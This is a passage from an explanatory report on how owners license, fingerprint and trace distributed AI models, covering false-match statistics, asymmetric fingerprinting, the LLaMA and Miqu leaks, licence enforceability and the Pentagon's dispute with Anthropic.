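Chip licensing applies the same idea to computing power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes AI chips that work only with a valid digital licence. A regulator or manufacturer could sign a licence for a particular chip and set the licence to expire on a certain date or after a certain amount of computing. The chip would check the signature itself, without an internet connection, and stop working when the licence runs out.

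Such a licence would help a government restrict large-scale AI development, but it would be less useful to a model's owner, because a chip with a valid licence would run a stolen model as readily as a licensed one unless it also checked which model it was running. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical tampering as an open problem, since the attackers might include governments. Manufacturers would also have to build the mechanism into new chips years before anyone could rely on it.

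### Comparing the ways to distribute a model

Hosted access is the safest choice for most owners who fear serious misuse. Encrypted weights are a reasonable alternative for customers who can't share their data, particularly if a cloud provider the owner trusts runs the hardware. The table lists the options roughly in order of how much the owner gives up, from least to most.

| Way to distribute | Control over use | What the owner can trace | Privacy of licensee's data | Offline use | Revocation | Cost per licensee |
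|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Can check every request | An account | Provider handles the data | No | Immediate | Account checks; computing for each request |
| Full OML, with permission for every use | Can refuse any request, if the check holds | The account that requested permission | Depends on the method; homomorphic encryption reveals answers to the owner | No | Immediate | A token for each use; encryption makes computing very expensive |
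| Encrypted weights in an enclave | Program enforces limits, if the hardware holds | Marked outputs; a leaked copy only if the weights are marked | Data stay in the enclave | Between key renewals | At the next renewal | Key release; compatible hardware |
| OML 1.0 | Penalties after a violation | Unreported use in services that investigators can test | Data can stay local, but the licensee reports each use | Possible, with later reporting | None | Deposit, reporting and test questions |
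| CHIP copy | Blocks users without the passport until a licensee removes the lock | A leaked copy, while the passport layers are intact | Data stay local | Yes | None | About 1.3 to 2.1 minutes of computing for small image classifiers |
| Marked copy without a lock | None | A leaked copy or its outputs, while the mark survives | Data stay local | Yes | None | Milliseconds to minutes with most recent methods |
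| Identical copy for everyone | None | No individual licensee | Data stay local | Yes | None | One download |

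## From a recovered mark to a named licensee

The mark an owner recovers from a leaked copy or an image is a string of bits that resembles one licensee's mark. The resemblance may be a coincidence. Even if it isn't, it shows only whose copy the owner has found, and someone else may have leaked or misused that copy.

### How often an innocent licensee matches

Suppose the marks have 48 bits and the owner accepts a match if at least 40 agree. If the bits from an unrelated image are random, each has an even chance of agreeing with a given licensee's. The probability that 40 or more agree is

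P = (1/2⁴⁸) · Σ C(48, i), summed from i = 40 to 48

where C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of 48. This comes to about 1.65 in a million, which is strong evidence if the owner had one suspect in mind beforehand. But an owner who searches through a million licensees should expect 1.65 innocent matches, and there is an 81% chance of at least one.

| Bits that must agree | Expected innocent matches, 10,000 licensees | Expected innocent matches, 1 million licensees | Cropped images the owner misses |
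|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.017 | 1.65 | 3.5% |
| 42 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 17% |
| 44 | 0.000008 | 0.0008 | 48% |

The last column shows the drawback of a stricter rule. It is based on the 90.5% bit accuracy that Fei and colleagues measured for their extractor on cropped images, and on the assumption that errors are independent.

The number of images matters as much as the number of licensees. An owner who compares a million images from social media with 10,000 licensees makes ten billion comparisons. Even with a threshold of 44 bits, the owner should expect seven or eight false matches.

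The chance that an accused licensee is innocent therefore differs from the figure of 1.65 in a million, because it also depends on whether the image came from one of the owner's copies. If it did, the closest match is usually the right one, because about four in five matches to innocent licensees agree at exactly 40 bits. If the image came from another company's model, every matching licensee is innocent. A separate ownership mark would help the owner rule this out before searching for a licensee.

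### When the bits are not random

These figures assume that each recovered bit matches an innocent licensee's bit half the time, independently of the others. An owner can ensure this for a single image by choosing each bit of every mark by a fair coin toss and keeping the marks secret. An unrelated mark will then match about half the bits of any string the extractor reads.

The assumption fails across several edited images, because cropping or compression can bias the extractor's errors the same way in each image. If one cropped image matches an innocent licensee, the next may match for the same reason, so ten matches may be little stronger evidence than one. An owner who multiplied the ten small probabilities of a chance match would be far too confident that the licensee was responsible.

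Pooled copies cause a different problem, because colluders may be able to choose which bit appears wherever their marks differ. Suppose three colluders have learned an innocent licensee's 48-bit mark, perhaps from a stolen list. Their own marks all agree at about 12 positions, and the innocent licensee's mark matches about 6 of those by chance. At the other 36 positions, the colluders can choose the innocent licensee's bit. The combined copy then matches that licensee's mark at about 42 positions, enough to pass a 40-bit threshold.

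If the marks come from a code designed to catch colluders, the owner also has to compare them using the code's weighted score instead of counting matching bits. In a two-symbol Tardos code, any two licensees share about 75% of their bits on average, so about one innocent licensee in eight would match a leaked copy at at least 40 of 48 positions.

### From a copy to a person

A genuine match doesn't show how the copy got out. Pfitzmann and Waidner's *Anonymous Fingerprinting* (1997), a study of marks in digital goods such as pictures and music, notes that a real trial would have to consider whether someone had stolen the copy from an honest buyer. The same question applies to a model on a company's server, which contractors and intruders may be able to reach.

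The owner could also have leaked the copy. Pfitzmann and Waidner explain that a seller who uses ordinary marks cannot convince a third party of a buyer's guilt, because the leaked copy contains nothing that the seller "could not have made up himself".

Marks for AI models usually have this weakness. In PPMoE, for example, the owner keeps all the adapters and the list of codewords, and can rebuild any licensee's copy in seconds. A dishonest employee of the owner could do the same. A guilty licensee can point to this possibility as a defence, and an innocent one may be unable to prove that it happened.

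An owner who demonstrates PPMoE's shared triggers in open court also shows every other pirate which strings to block, which can make the triggers useless as evidence in later cases. But an accused licensee who can't see the triggers or the original weights can't check the match.

Liu, Shin and Wang expect owners to obtain a suspect's weights through a court order or by buying a copy on the grey market. They recommend relying mainly on the weights in a dispute and using the model's answers for a preliminary review. That would help keep the triggers secret, because the owner doesn't need them to find the adapters in the weights. Someone would still have to compare the suspect's weights with the original ones. A court could appoint a neutral expert to do this in confidence, though the accused licensee would then have to trust the expert's report.

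### Registering marks in advance

An owner who finds a leaked copy might assign its mark to whichever licensee is convenient to blame. Registering the marks before the first sale prevents this. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes the usual procedure for ownership claims, in which the developer gives the model and its identifying features to a trusted third party, which records the date.

The date shows who registered first, but not that the registered features belong to only one model. *FIT-Print* considers a dishonest developer who registers features that also match other developers' independently built models, and then claims those models. A registry should therefore test each new entry on unrelated models before accepting it.

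Licensee marks have to stay secret, so the owner can register a commitment instead of the mark, by publishing a hash of the licensee's name, the mark and a long random number. Nobody can read the mark from the hash, and the owner can't later substitute a different mark. In a dispute, the owner reveals the three inputs to a judge, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one.

Registration still doesn't stop an owner from putting a licensee's registered mark into another copy and leaking it. A registry also can't show that a copy has no unregistered marks. *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) raises this problem for models sold outright, where a seller who has left a hidden mark could later claim the model back. For licensee marks, a court could address the problem by accepting only registered marks as evidence.

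### Marks that the owner never sees

Cryptographers proposed a stronger remedy in 1996, called asymmetric fingerprinting. The buyer and seller create the marked copy together, but only the buyer sees the result. The seller learns the mark only if the copy turns up elsewhere. Since the seller could not have made that copy alone, finding it is evidence against the buyer.

Pfitzmann and Waidner base the mark on a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can make. The buyer signs a description of the purchase, hides the signature in a commitment, and gives the seller a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the signature is valid without revealing it. Another protocol then embeds the signature in the buyer's copy. If the seller later finds the copy, they extract the signature and show it to a court. The signature covers the description of the purchase, so the seller can't use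 it to accuse the buyer of leaking anything else.

Memon and Wong (1999) proposed a similar protocol for hidden marks in digital content. It relies on homomorphic encryption, as *Anonymous Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocol with Additive Homomorphism* (2008) explains.

A protocol of this kind might mark an AI model by raising or lowering some of its weights by 1, in suitable units. Suppose one of the owner's weights is 50. A trusted third party chooses +1, encrypts it with the licensee's public key and sends it to the owner. The owner encrypts 50 with the same key, adds the two encrypted numbers and sends the sum to the licensee, who decrypts it and gets 51. The owner doesn't know whether the licensee has 49 or 51. With 48 such weights, the owner would have one chance in 281 trillion of guessing the whole mark.

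None of the marking methods for AI models described so far uses such a protocol. PPMoE could in principle, because it makes copies by adding adapters to the weights, and this kind of encryption allows addition. But the owner would have to process every changed weight in encrypted form, which would take far longer than the few seconds it now takes to make a copy.

Space is another obstacle, because digital signatures are usually hundreds of bits long. Pfitzmann and Waidner suggest giving the seller an encrypted signature and embedding only the key. But a typical key is still 128 bits long, while a standard PPMoE codeword holds 32 bits and the marks in image generators usually hold 48 or fewer.

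Some early versions also needed the buyer's help at the trial, which could be a problem if the buyer had lost a password. *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-Repudiation* (Pfitzmann and Sadeghi, 2000) describes a scheme that gives the seller enough evidence to convince a court without the buyer's help.

Asymmetric fingerprinting does not solve the problem of theft. Pfitzmann and Waidner guarantee that an honest buyer will not be found guilty, but only if the buyer keeps the copy secret. A licensee whose server is hacked is not protected, because the thief's copy contains the licensee's genuine signature.

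### A certified limit on false accusations

*ZK-Trace*, which Karim, Raichur and colleagues completed in September 2026, deals mainly with accidental matches. Their example is a network of ten stations that monitor interference with satellite navigation. Each station has a copy of a model that recognises jamming, and a leaked copy would help an attacker find signals that the model misses.

Before sending out a copy, the operator trains a secret 512-bit Tardos codeword into it and registers a commitment to that codeword. If a copy leaks, the operator reads its bits and scores every station. With ten stations, the threshold for an accusation is about 101 points.

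The operator then calculates an upper limit on the chance that any innocent station would score so highly against the bits actually recovered:

P ≤ N · e^(−αz) · M₁ · M₂ · … · M₅₁₂

N is the number of stations, z is the threshold, and α is a positive number that the operator chooses to make the limit as low as possible. M₁ is the average of e^(α · points) over the bits an innocent station might have at the first position, and M₂ and the rest are the same averages for the later positions. If a 1 has a probability of 10% at some position and the recovered bit is 1, an innocent station gains 3 points with probability 10% and loses 0.33 with probability 90%. With α = 0.2, M = 1.02 for that position. If all 512 positions gave about 1.02, the limit for ten stations would be about 0.0004.

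The calculation treats the recovered bits as given and the innocent stations' bits as random, so it holds even if editing or averaging damaged the recovered bits in a regular pattern. Karim and colleagues allow a total risk of 0.001 per investigation and reserve half of it for a second test, which looks for a leaker who has tried to reverse the codeword. If a score passes the threshold but the calculated limit is too high, they treat the result only as a lead.

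In tests on a simulated network and on ordinary photographs, the method identified the source of all 160 single copies. It named at least one colluder for 712 of 720 pairs of averaged copies and never named an innocent station. In half of the coalitions tested, an older code called DeepMarks named an innocent participant, because it assumes that the owner reads every bit correctly.

The limit of 0.001 applies to one investigation. An owner who ran 100 investigations could have up to a 10% chance of accusing someone innocent at least once, and would need to divide the permitted risk among the investigations. The limit also depends on the leaked copy revealing nothing about innocent stations' codewords. It would not hold if colluders stole the list of codewords and used it to make their combined copy resemble an innocent station's.

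Each station also has a private key as its credential and can give a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the key. The proof repeats a short test 331 times. Someone without the key has at most a two-thirds chance of passing each round, so passing all of them by luck is practically impossible. The proof confirms that the party in a dispute is the registered station, but it does not show whether the station leaked anything, since guilty and innocent stations both have valid keys.

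Karim and colleagues assume that the operator who issues and traces copies is honest. They acknowledge that an operator who knows a station's codeword could embed it again, and that their method can't distinguish a leak by the server from a leak by the station. A signed delivery receipt would help prove that the station received the copy, but not that the operator kept no duplicate. Only a protocol that hides the marked copy from the operator would rule that out.

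The marks also reduced the accuracy of each station's copy by about 4.5 percentage points, a larger loss than most commercial licensees would accept. A leaker could erase the marks by training a new model on the copy's answers. A more selective attack reversed one kind of mark and scrambled another. It escaped detection in 5 of 20 trials, and in all 20 with twice as much computing. With four times as much, the attack overshot and the second test detected it every time.

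### How Meta could have traced the LLaMA leak

In both of the best-known leaks, the owner had given the model to selected outsiders. Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and offered it to approved researchers. Within days, someone posted the full model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that the leaker had included a unique identifier meant to catch leakers in the leaked model. Shawn Presser, who posts as shawwn, suggests a simpler explanation in an interview he gave The Verge in March 2023, the transcript of which he published. While downloading the leaked files, he found a working link to Meta's server among them. He believes Meta had created the link for the leaker, who then included it by accident.

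Presser expected Meta to find the leaker by comparing the link with its list of approved users. The weights themselves probably carried no individual mark. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, the researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked version with the one Meta had distributed and found them identical.

The link was good evidence of whose download had leaked, but weaker evidence of who had leaked it, because anyone with the link could use it, as Presser did. He also told his followers about it, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He then put the model on another server, and assumes thousands of people downloaded it from there. From then on, Meta's download records could have included many people who had used one approved researcher's link.

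Meta's public actions were aimed at the copies. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta had asked for a copy to be removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it defended how it releases models. None of these accounts reports that Meta named the leaker.

In a June 2023 letter, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, what it had done to track the model's distribution and use, and whether it had considered offering hosted access instead (U.S. Senate, 2023).

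### What Mistral's chief executive disclosed

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unknown language model on Hugging Face. Its strong performance, and a prompt format it shared with models by the French company Mistral, led people to guess where it came from. A few days later, VentureBeat (2024) reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had written that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and "watermarked" version of an old Mistral model.

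Mensch did not say that the watermark had identified the customer. It may have been an ownership mark, the same in every copy. If it was a licensee mark, a few bits would have been enough to tell the customers apart, because Mistral had given the model to only a few. With so few, Mistral could also have found the source by asking them.

Even a licensee mark would not normally identify an employee, unless Mistral had given each employee a separate copy. The company must have learned of the employee's role some other way, perhaps from the customer's records or a confession. A mark also does not show whether a leak was deliberate. Xu, Yue and colleagues describe the release as inadvertent, while Mensch's "over-enthusiastic" suggests that the employee meant to share the model.

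Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not ask for the model's removal. The files were still there when VentureBeat published its story.

Liu, Shin and Wang cite both leaks as reasons to mark each licensee's copy. Both show that selected recipients leak models, but neither shows a mark in the weights being used to identify a leaker. In Meta's case the useful clue was an ordinary download link, which a more careful leaker would have left out. A licensee mark would have been harder to remove than the link, and would have helped most if Meta had approved thousands of people.

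### A later case involving hosted access

Fortune (2026) reported in April that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission since its release. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

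The group reportedly had access to the model, not a copy of its weights, so a mark that identifies leaked copies would not have helped. Account records might lead Anthropic to the supplier, but finding the people involved would require the supplier's own records. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. An owner can narrow such a search by requiring each licensee to give every employee a separate login and keep the records.

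## What licence terms forbid and how far they can be enforced

An owner who wants to forbid particular uses, or to make each licensee give every employee a separate login, has to write those terms into the licence, because a mark only identifies a copy and a lock only checks who is using it.

### What a model licence contains

Licences for downloadable models usually state who may use the model and at what scale, whether they may pass it on, what credit they must give the owner, and what they must not do with it. Meta's April 2024 licence for Llama 3 covers all of these. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for separate permission. Others may use the model commercially and redistribute it, but they must include a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". A separate policy lists forbidden uses, including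 harassment.

Some model owners set limits based on the user's revenue. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, quote terms from the image service Midjourney under which companies earning more than $1 million a year own their images only if they subscribe to a Pro or Mega plan. They also point out that AI companies commonly tell users that they own the model's output, yet forbid them to train a competing model on it.

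The 2022 licence for Stable Diffusion 2 forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". It also reserves the owner's right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". Google's April 2024 terms for its Gemma models reserved the same right.

With hosted access, the owner can exercise that right by closing an account. With a downloaded copy, the clause alone gives the owner no way to cut off use, because the weights file has no built-in connection to the owner and a licensee can run it on a computer with no internet access. The clause becomes useful if the owner has also built in a technical control, such as an enclave that needs a new key every week. If the owner then withheld keys from a licensee who had broken the terms, the licensee would find it hard to claim that the owner had broken the contract.

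### Responsible AI Licenses

In a paper first circulated in 2020, Contractor and colleagues made the founding argument for restricting uses of AI by licence. Companies and institutes had by then published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could enforce them, and laws were slow to arrive. Developers who feared misuse could hold a model back, as OpenAI did when it first released only a small version of GPT-2 and later offered GPT-3 only through hosted access. A licence would let them release a model and still set limits on its use. If a licensee ignored the limits, the developer could sue for breach of contract or infringement of intellectual property.

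Several of the same researchers belong to an initiative called Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which gave its name to this type of licence. The language model BLOOM, the code generator StarCoder and Stable Diffusion have RAIL licences. Meta, Google and DeepSeek have released models with similar restrictions in their own wording.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, studied which restrictions people choose. They put a licence generator online in March 2024 and analysed the 308 licences users had made with it by May 2025. The tool inserted ten compulsory clauses and offered 15 optional ones. More than half of the licences covered a model and nearly half covered source code. Research-only licences were the most common type.

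Clauses against deceiving people, breaking the law and spreading malware appeared most often. Clauses against uses that risk death or injury appeared least often, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to how hard it is to imagine a text generator physically hurting someone. The compulsory clauses may explain part of this pattern. The users had sought out a tool for writing restrictive licences, so their choices are weak evidence of what developers in general would choose.

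McDuff and colleagues also examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12.1% of the licensed models restricted how people could use them, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. They describe adoption of use restrictions as growing, and the number of restricted models has risen. But they also cite an earlier estimate that the share of restricted models was over 20% around the end of 2023, so unless the two studies counted differently, the share has fallen.

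Open-source advocates object to these licences because they believe everyone should be free to run software for any purpose. Someone who dislikes one model's terms can also often avoid them by choosing another model, since Mistral, Alibaba, IBM and Microsoft have all released prominent models without use restrictions.

McDuff and colleagues argue that the most urgent need is tools that show whether licensees obey the terms. Existing code scanners can find a licensed component inside a program, but they can't detect whether someone is using the program to spread disinformation. They suggest a public system for reporting violations, along with fingerprints in models and watermarks in their output. On Hugging Face, where everyone downloads the same file for most models, these marks could identify the model that produced an output but not the licensee who used it. A person would still have to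 judge whether the use broke the terms.

### Copyright in the weights

Copyright would give an owner the widest protection, because it binds everyone, including people who never agreed to a licence. Henderson and Lemley argue that it probably doesn't protect model weights in the United States.

Henderson and Lemley's argument begins with authorship. The US Copyright Office protects only works whose creative content a human controlled. It compares a prompt to an image generator with instructions to a commissioned artist, since the machine decides how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley see training similarly, because developers choose the data and the method but an algorithm sets the billions of numbers that make up the model.

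US law does not allow copyright in a procedure or method of operation, even one devised by a human. Weights arguably fall under this exclusion because they specify how a computer should turn an input into an output.

The best counterargument is that a compiled program is also a long string of numbers that no one can easily read, and a US appeals court ruled in 1983 that copying one infringes copyright. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiled program is a translation of code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

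An owner might instead claim the weights as a compilation of the training data. That would require creativity in selecting and arranging the data, but companies mostly do this with automated tools. The United States also has no separate right in databases.

This is a prediction about how courts will rule. Henderson and Lemley call the legal position uncertain and say it needs a test case.

### What a breach amounts to

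If copyright protects the weights, breaching the licence can also infringe copyright. Open-source licences rely on this. They permit copying on certain conditions, and someone who ignores the conditions loses the permission.

But a user can breach a licence without infringing copyright. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned players of the online game World of Warcraft who used a program to play for them, which the game's terms forbade. A US appeals court held that they had broken the contract but not infringed copyright, because the forbidden act did not involve copying or altering the game. Similarly, using a model for disinformation could breach its licence without infringing copyright.

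If copyright does not protect the weights, the owner has to rely mainly on the contract. But federal copyright law overrides a state-law contract claim that would give the owner much the same control as copyright. US courts disagree about how far this rule, called pre-emption, goes. In 1996 one appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use of a database that copyright did not protect. In 2022 another rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius, which did not own the lyrics it accused Google of copying in breach of its terms.

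Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competing models to be the hardest terms to enforce when someone distils a model from another model's answers, because the AI company doesn't own those answers. Bans on harmful uses have a better chance, because they protect people from harms such as deception and impersonation instead of controlling who may copy. Promises to pay are easier still to enforce, and usually survive even in the stricter courts. An owner who licenses a model for a fee therefore has a stronger case over unpaid fees than over a forbidden use.

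An owner who wins in court may still collect little, because the financial loss from a forbidden use is hard to prove. A deposit like the one in OML 1.0 would help, since the owner would not have to collect the money afterwards. However, courts may refuse to enforce a sum far larger than any likely loss.

### People who never agreed

A contract binds only those who made it. Suppose a licensee posts its copy of a model on a website and a stranger downloads it. The licensee has broken the contract, and the owner can sue if a mark or other evidence identifies the licensee. But the stranger, who may be the one doing the harm, never agreed to the contract, so without copyright the owner has much weaker legal grounds to act against them.

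The same gap affects a model's answers. If a ChatGPT user publishes a large collection of them, another company can train on it without accepting OpenAI's terms.

Trade secret law offers a private licensor some help because a private licence can impose an enforceable duty of secrecy. Henderson and Lemley consider the law weak for anything an owner shares with the public, because it depends on such a duty. US law also allows a claim against someone who acquires a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it leaked in breach of that duty. The protection ends once the secret is widely known, so an owner would have to act quickly.

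Laws against hacking are less useful. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that someone with lawful access to a computer system does not break the federal anti-hacking law merely by using that access in a forbidden way. A licensee who breaks the use terms is in a similar position.

US law also prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office has taken the position that getting around a model's safety training, with clever prompts or by fine-tuning, does not count as breaking a lock. A passport lock such as CHIP's looks more like the kind of lock the law covers. But if copyright does not protect the weights, this law probably does not protect a lock on them either, and a licensee who removed it would have broken only the contract.

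### Access gates on sharing platforms

Hugging Face lets a model's owner restrict downloads to approved accounts. To request access, a visitor must log in, share their username and email address with the owner, and accept the terms. The owner can approve all requests automatically or review each one.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that terms posted on a web page always form a valid contract. A gate gives the owner better evidence of one, because it shows that a particular account accepted the terms. It also gives the owner a list of downloaders.

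Requiring approval for access has no further effect once an approved user has the files. Henderson and Lemley note that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences, and the next person may not need approval to download them. The owner can't trace a re-uploaded copy to the user who shared it, because every user's files are identical.

A platform could fix this by marking each download differently, as the WOUAF method does for image generators. The platform would have to store or compute a separate file for each user, but that seems practical for a model with a few thousand approved users.

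### Licence laundering

Restrictions can also disappear as other developers build on a model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) call this licence laundering in *Don't Trust the Label*. They traced 232,270 supply chains, each running from a Hugging Face dataset, through a model trained on it, to a GitHub application that uses the model. They grouped the licences by the obligations each imposes. The groups include machine-learning licences, such as the RAIL licences and Meta's Llama licence, and permissive licences, which allow almost any use.

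The dataset, model and application all had a known licence in 87,639 of these chains. Of those, 32,901 (37.5%) lost at least one type of licence along the way. Most of the loss happened before the model reached anyone. A type of licence disappeared only between the dataset and the model in 23.9% of the chains, only between the model and the application in 5.5%, and at both steps in 8.1%.

The overall figure understates the problem for an owner who restricts uses, because many of the chains involve permissive licences, which are easy to preserve. Permissive licences lasted from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while machine-learning licences were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. StarCoder's licence restricts how people may use the model, but of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 had a different type of licence.

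Jewitt and colleagues compared licence labels, not the full legal texts, and a missing label does not cancel an obligation. An application's licence may cover only its own code, while the model it downloads remains under the model's licence. The study therefore shows that people who use the application often get no notice of the model's restrictions, but those restrictions may still be legally binding.

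The sample was also unusual because the study could only include models that declare their training data, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face do. Their developers may follow licences more or less carefully than others. In the full sample, 62.3% of chains included at least one item with no declared licence, which leaves the next developer with no licence terms to pass on.

### Enforcement so far

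When Henderson and Lemley published their article in 2025, no AI company had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms of use. Companies had only suspended some accounts. Possible cases included the use of Stable Diffusion to make fake nude images of real people, which its licence forbids. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites offering such images in August 2024, but relied on California's law against unfair business practices, not on the licence.

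The largest AI companies can afford to enforce their terms in court, but Henderson and Lemley think they hold back partly because a defeat could set a precedent against them. Many have trained their own models on material copied from other websites, some of which had terms forbidding it, so a judge might have little sympathy. Companies also leave some of their rules unenforced. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even when the terms prohibited it.

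Accusations have been more common than lawsuits. In early 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. A member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, said DeepSeek had competed unfairly by breaking OpenAI's terms. When Anthropic found Chinese companies distilling Claude on a large scale, it banned their accounts. Publicity has also worked in disputes over attribution, as in the Llama3-V case.

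Supporters of restrictive licences can argue that a licence can be useful without a lawsuit. Contractor and colleagues present licences partly as a way to establish norms and show that developers take their responsibilities seriously. This argument is plausible for large companies, whose lawyers read licences and would rather avoid a dispute. It is much weaker for someone making fake nude images at home. Developers also can't follow a norm they never see, so it matters that labels are lost between models and applications.

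Henderson and Lemley want legislatures rather than companies to decide which uses of AI to forbid, and they warn policymakers not to rely on private terms. Meta encouraged such reliance in 2024, when it cited its use policy in answer to a US government question about the risks of open models. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes that the law void problematic terms and penalise companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

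A law can also strengthen a licence. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated content and to make their licensees keep the system able to add it. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled this feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute as well as the contract, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone owns the weights. But the provider still has to find out that the feature was disabled, which is difficult if the licensee runs the model privately.

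### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A licensee may also be powerful enough to reject the owner's terms. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms allowed many military and intelligence uses but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

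Anthropic's restriction on the Pentagon's use of its model was "a purely contractual limit", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them.

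In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

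The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government had earlier relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models running on military systems. By the time of the ruling, it no longer disputed that Anthropic lacked such access, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

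On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the case depended on the meaning of a few verbs. The law covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this required hostile intent. The majority disagreed and considered Anthropic's actions regardless of its reasons, reading "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it.

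Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that under this reading a contractor becomes a supply chain risk simply by being willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

Commentators who filed briefs in the case still disagree. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic, says the ruling undermines companies' freedom to set their own commercial terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations. In April, MeriTalk quoted the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, who similarly wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

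Thayer's concern is reasonable when a supplier can switch a system off during an operation. It is harder to apply to Claude Gov, because Anthropic had only a contract to rely on. The majority's reading would fit stronger controls much better, because an owner who can revoke a passport or withhold the weekly key to an enclave can plainly "decline to allow" the model's use. A military customer therefore has more reason to reject such a control the better it works. The ruling concerns US national security purchasing, so an ordinary company could not have a supplier designated this way, but it could refuse to buy a model that someone else can turn off.

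On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, so the designation remained in force.

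## Who is responsible when a licensee misuses a model

A travel company licenses an image model to illustrate its brochures. An employee uses the company's copy to make photographs of a real villa that is not for rent, advertises it under a false name, and keeps a customer's €3,000 deposit. The customer complains to the model's owner, who finds that the mark in the photographs matches the travel company's copy. In this hypothetical case, the match is correct.

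The employee is responsible for the fraud. Whether the travel company or the model's owner is also liable depends on who makes the claim, because the two companies can divide liability between themselves by contract but can't waive the customer's rights.

### What the owner can demand

The owner's rights against the travel company come mainly from the licence. A record-keeping clause can require the company to log which employee used the model and when, and an audit clause can let the owner inspect those logs. The company can also use the logs to look for the login that produced the photographs. Without logs, the photographs can be traced only as far as the company.

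The licence may also contain an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If the customer sued the owner, the indemnity would require the travel company to pay the owner's legal costs and any damages. A termination clause lets the owner end the licence, but this doesn't remove copies of the model from the company's computers.

An indemnity protects the model's owner only if the licensee can pay. Suppose a court orders the owner to pay €40,000 to someone injured by a licensee's use of the model. The owner has to pay and then recover the money from the licensee, so if the licensee is bankrupt, the owner bears the loss. An owner with thousands of small licensees should probably require them to carry insurance.

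### What the victim can demand

The customer's best claim is against the employee, but the employee may have spent the money. Many legal systems make employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but a private fraud under a false name may fall outside that rule. Her claim against the travel company would be stronger if the company had ignored earlier complaints.

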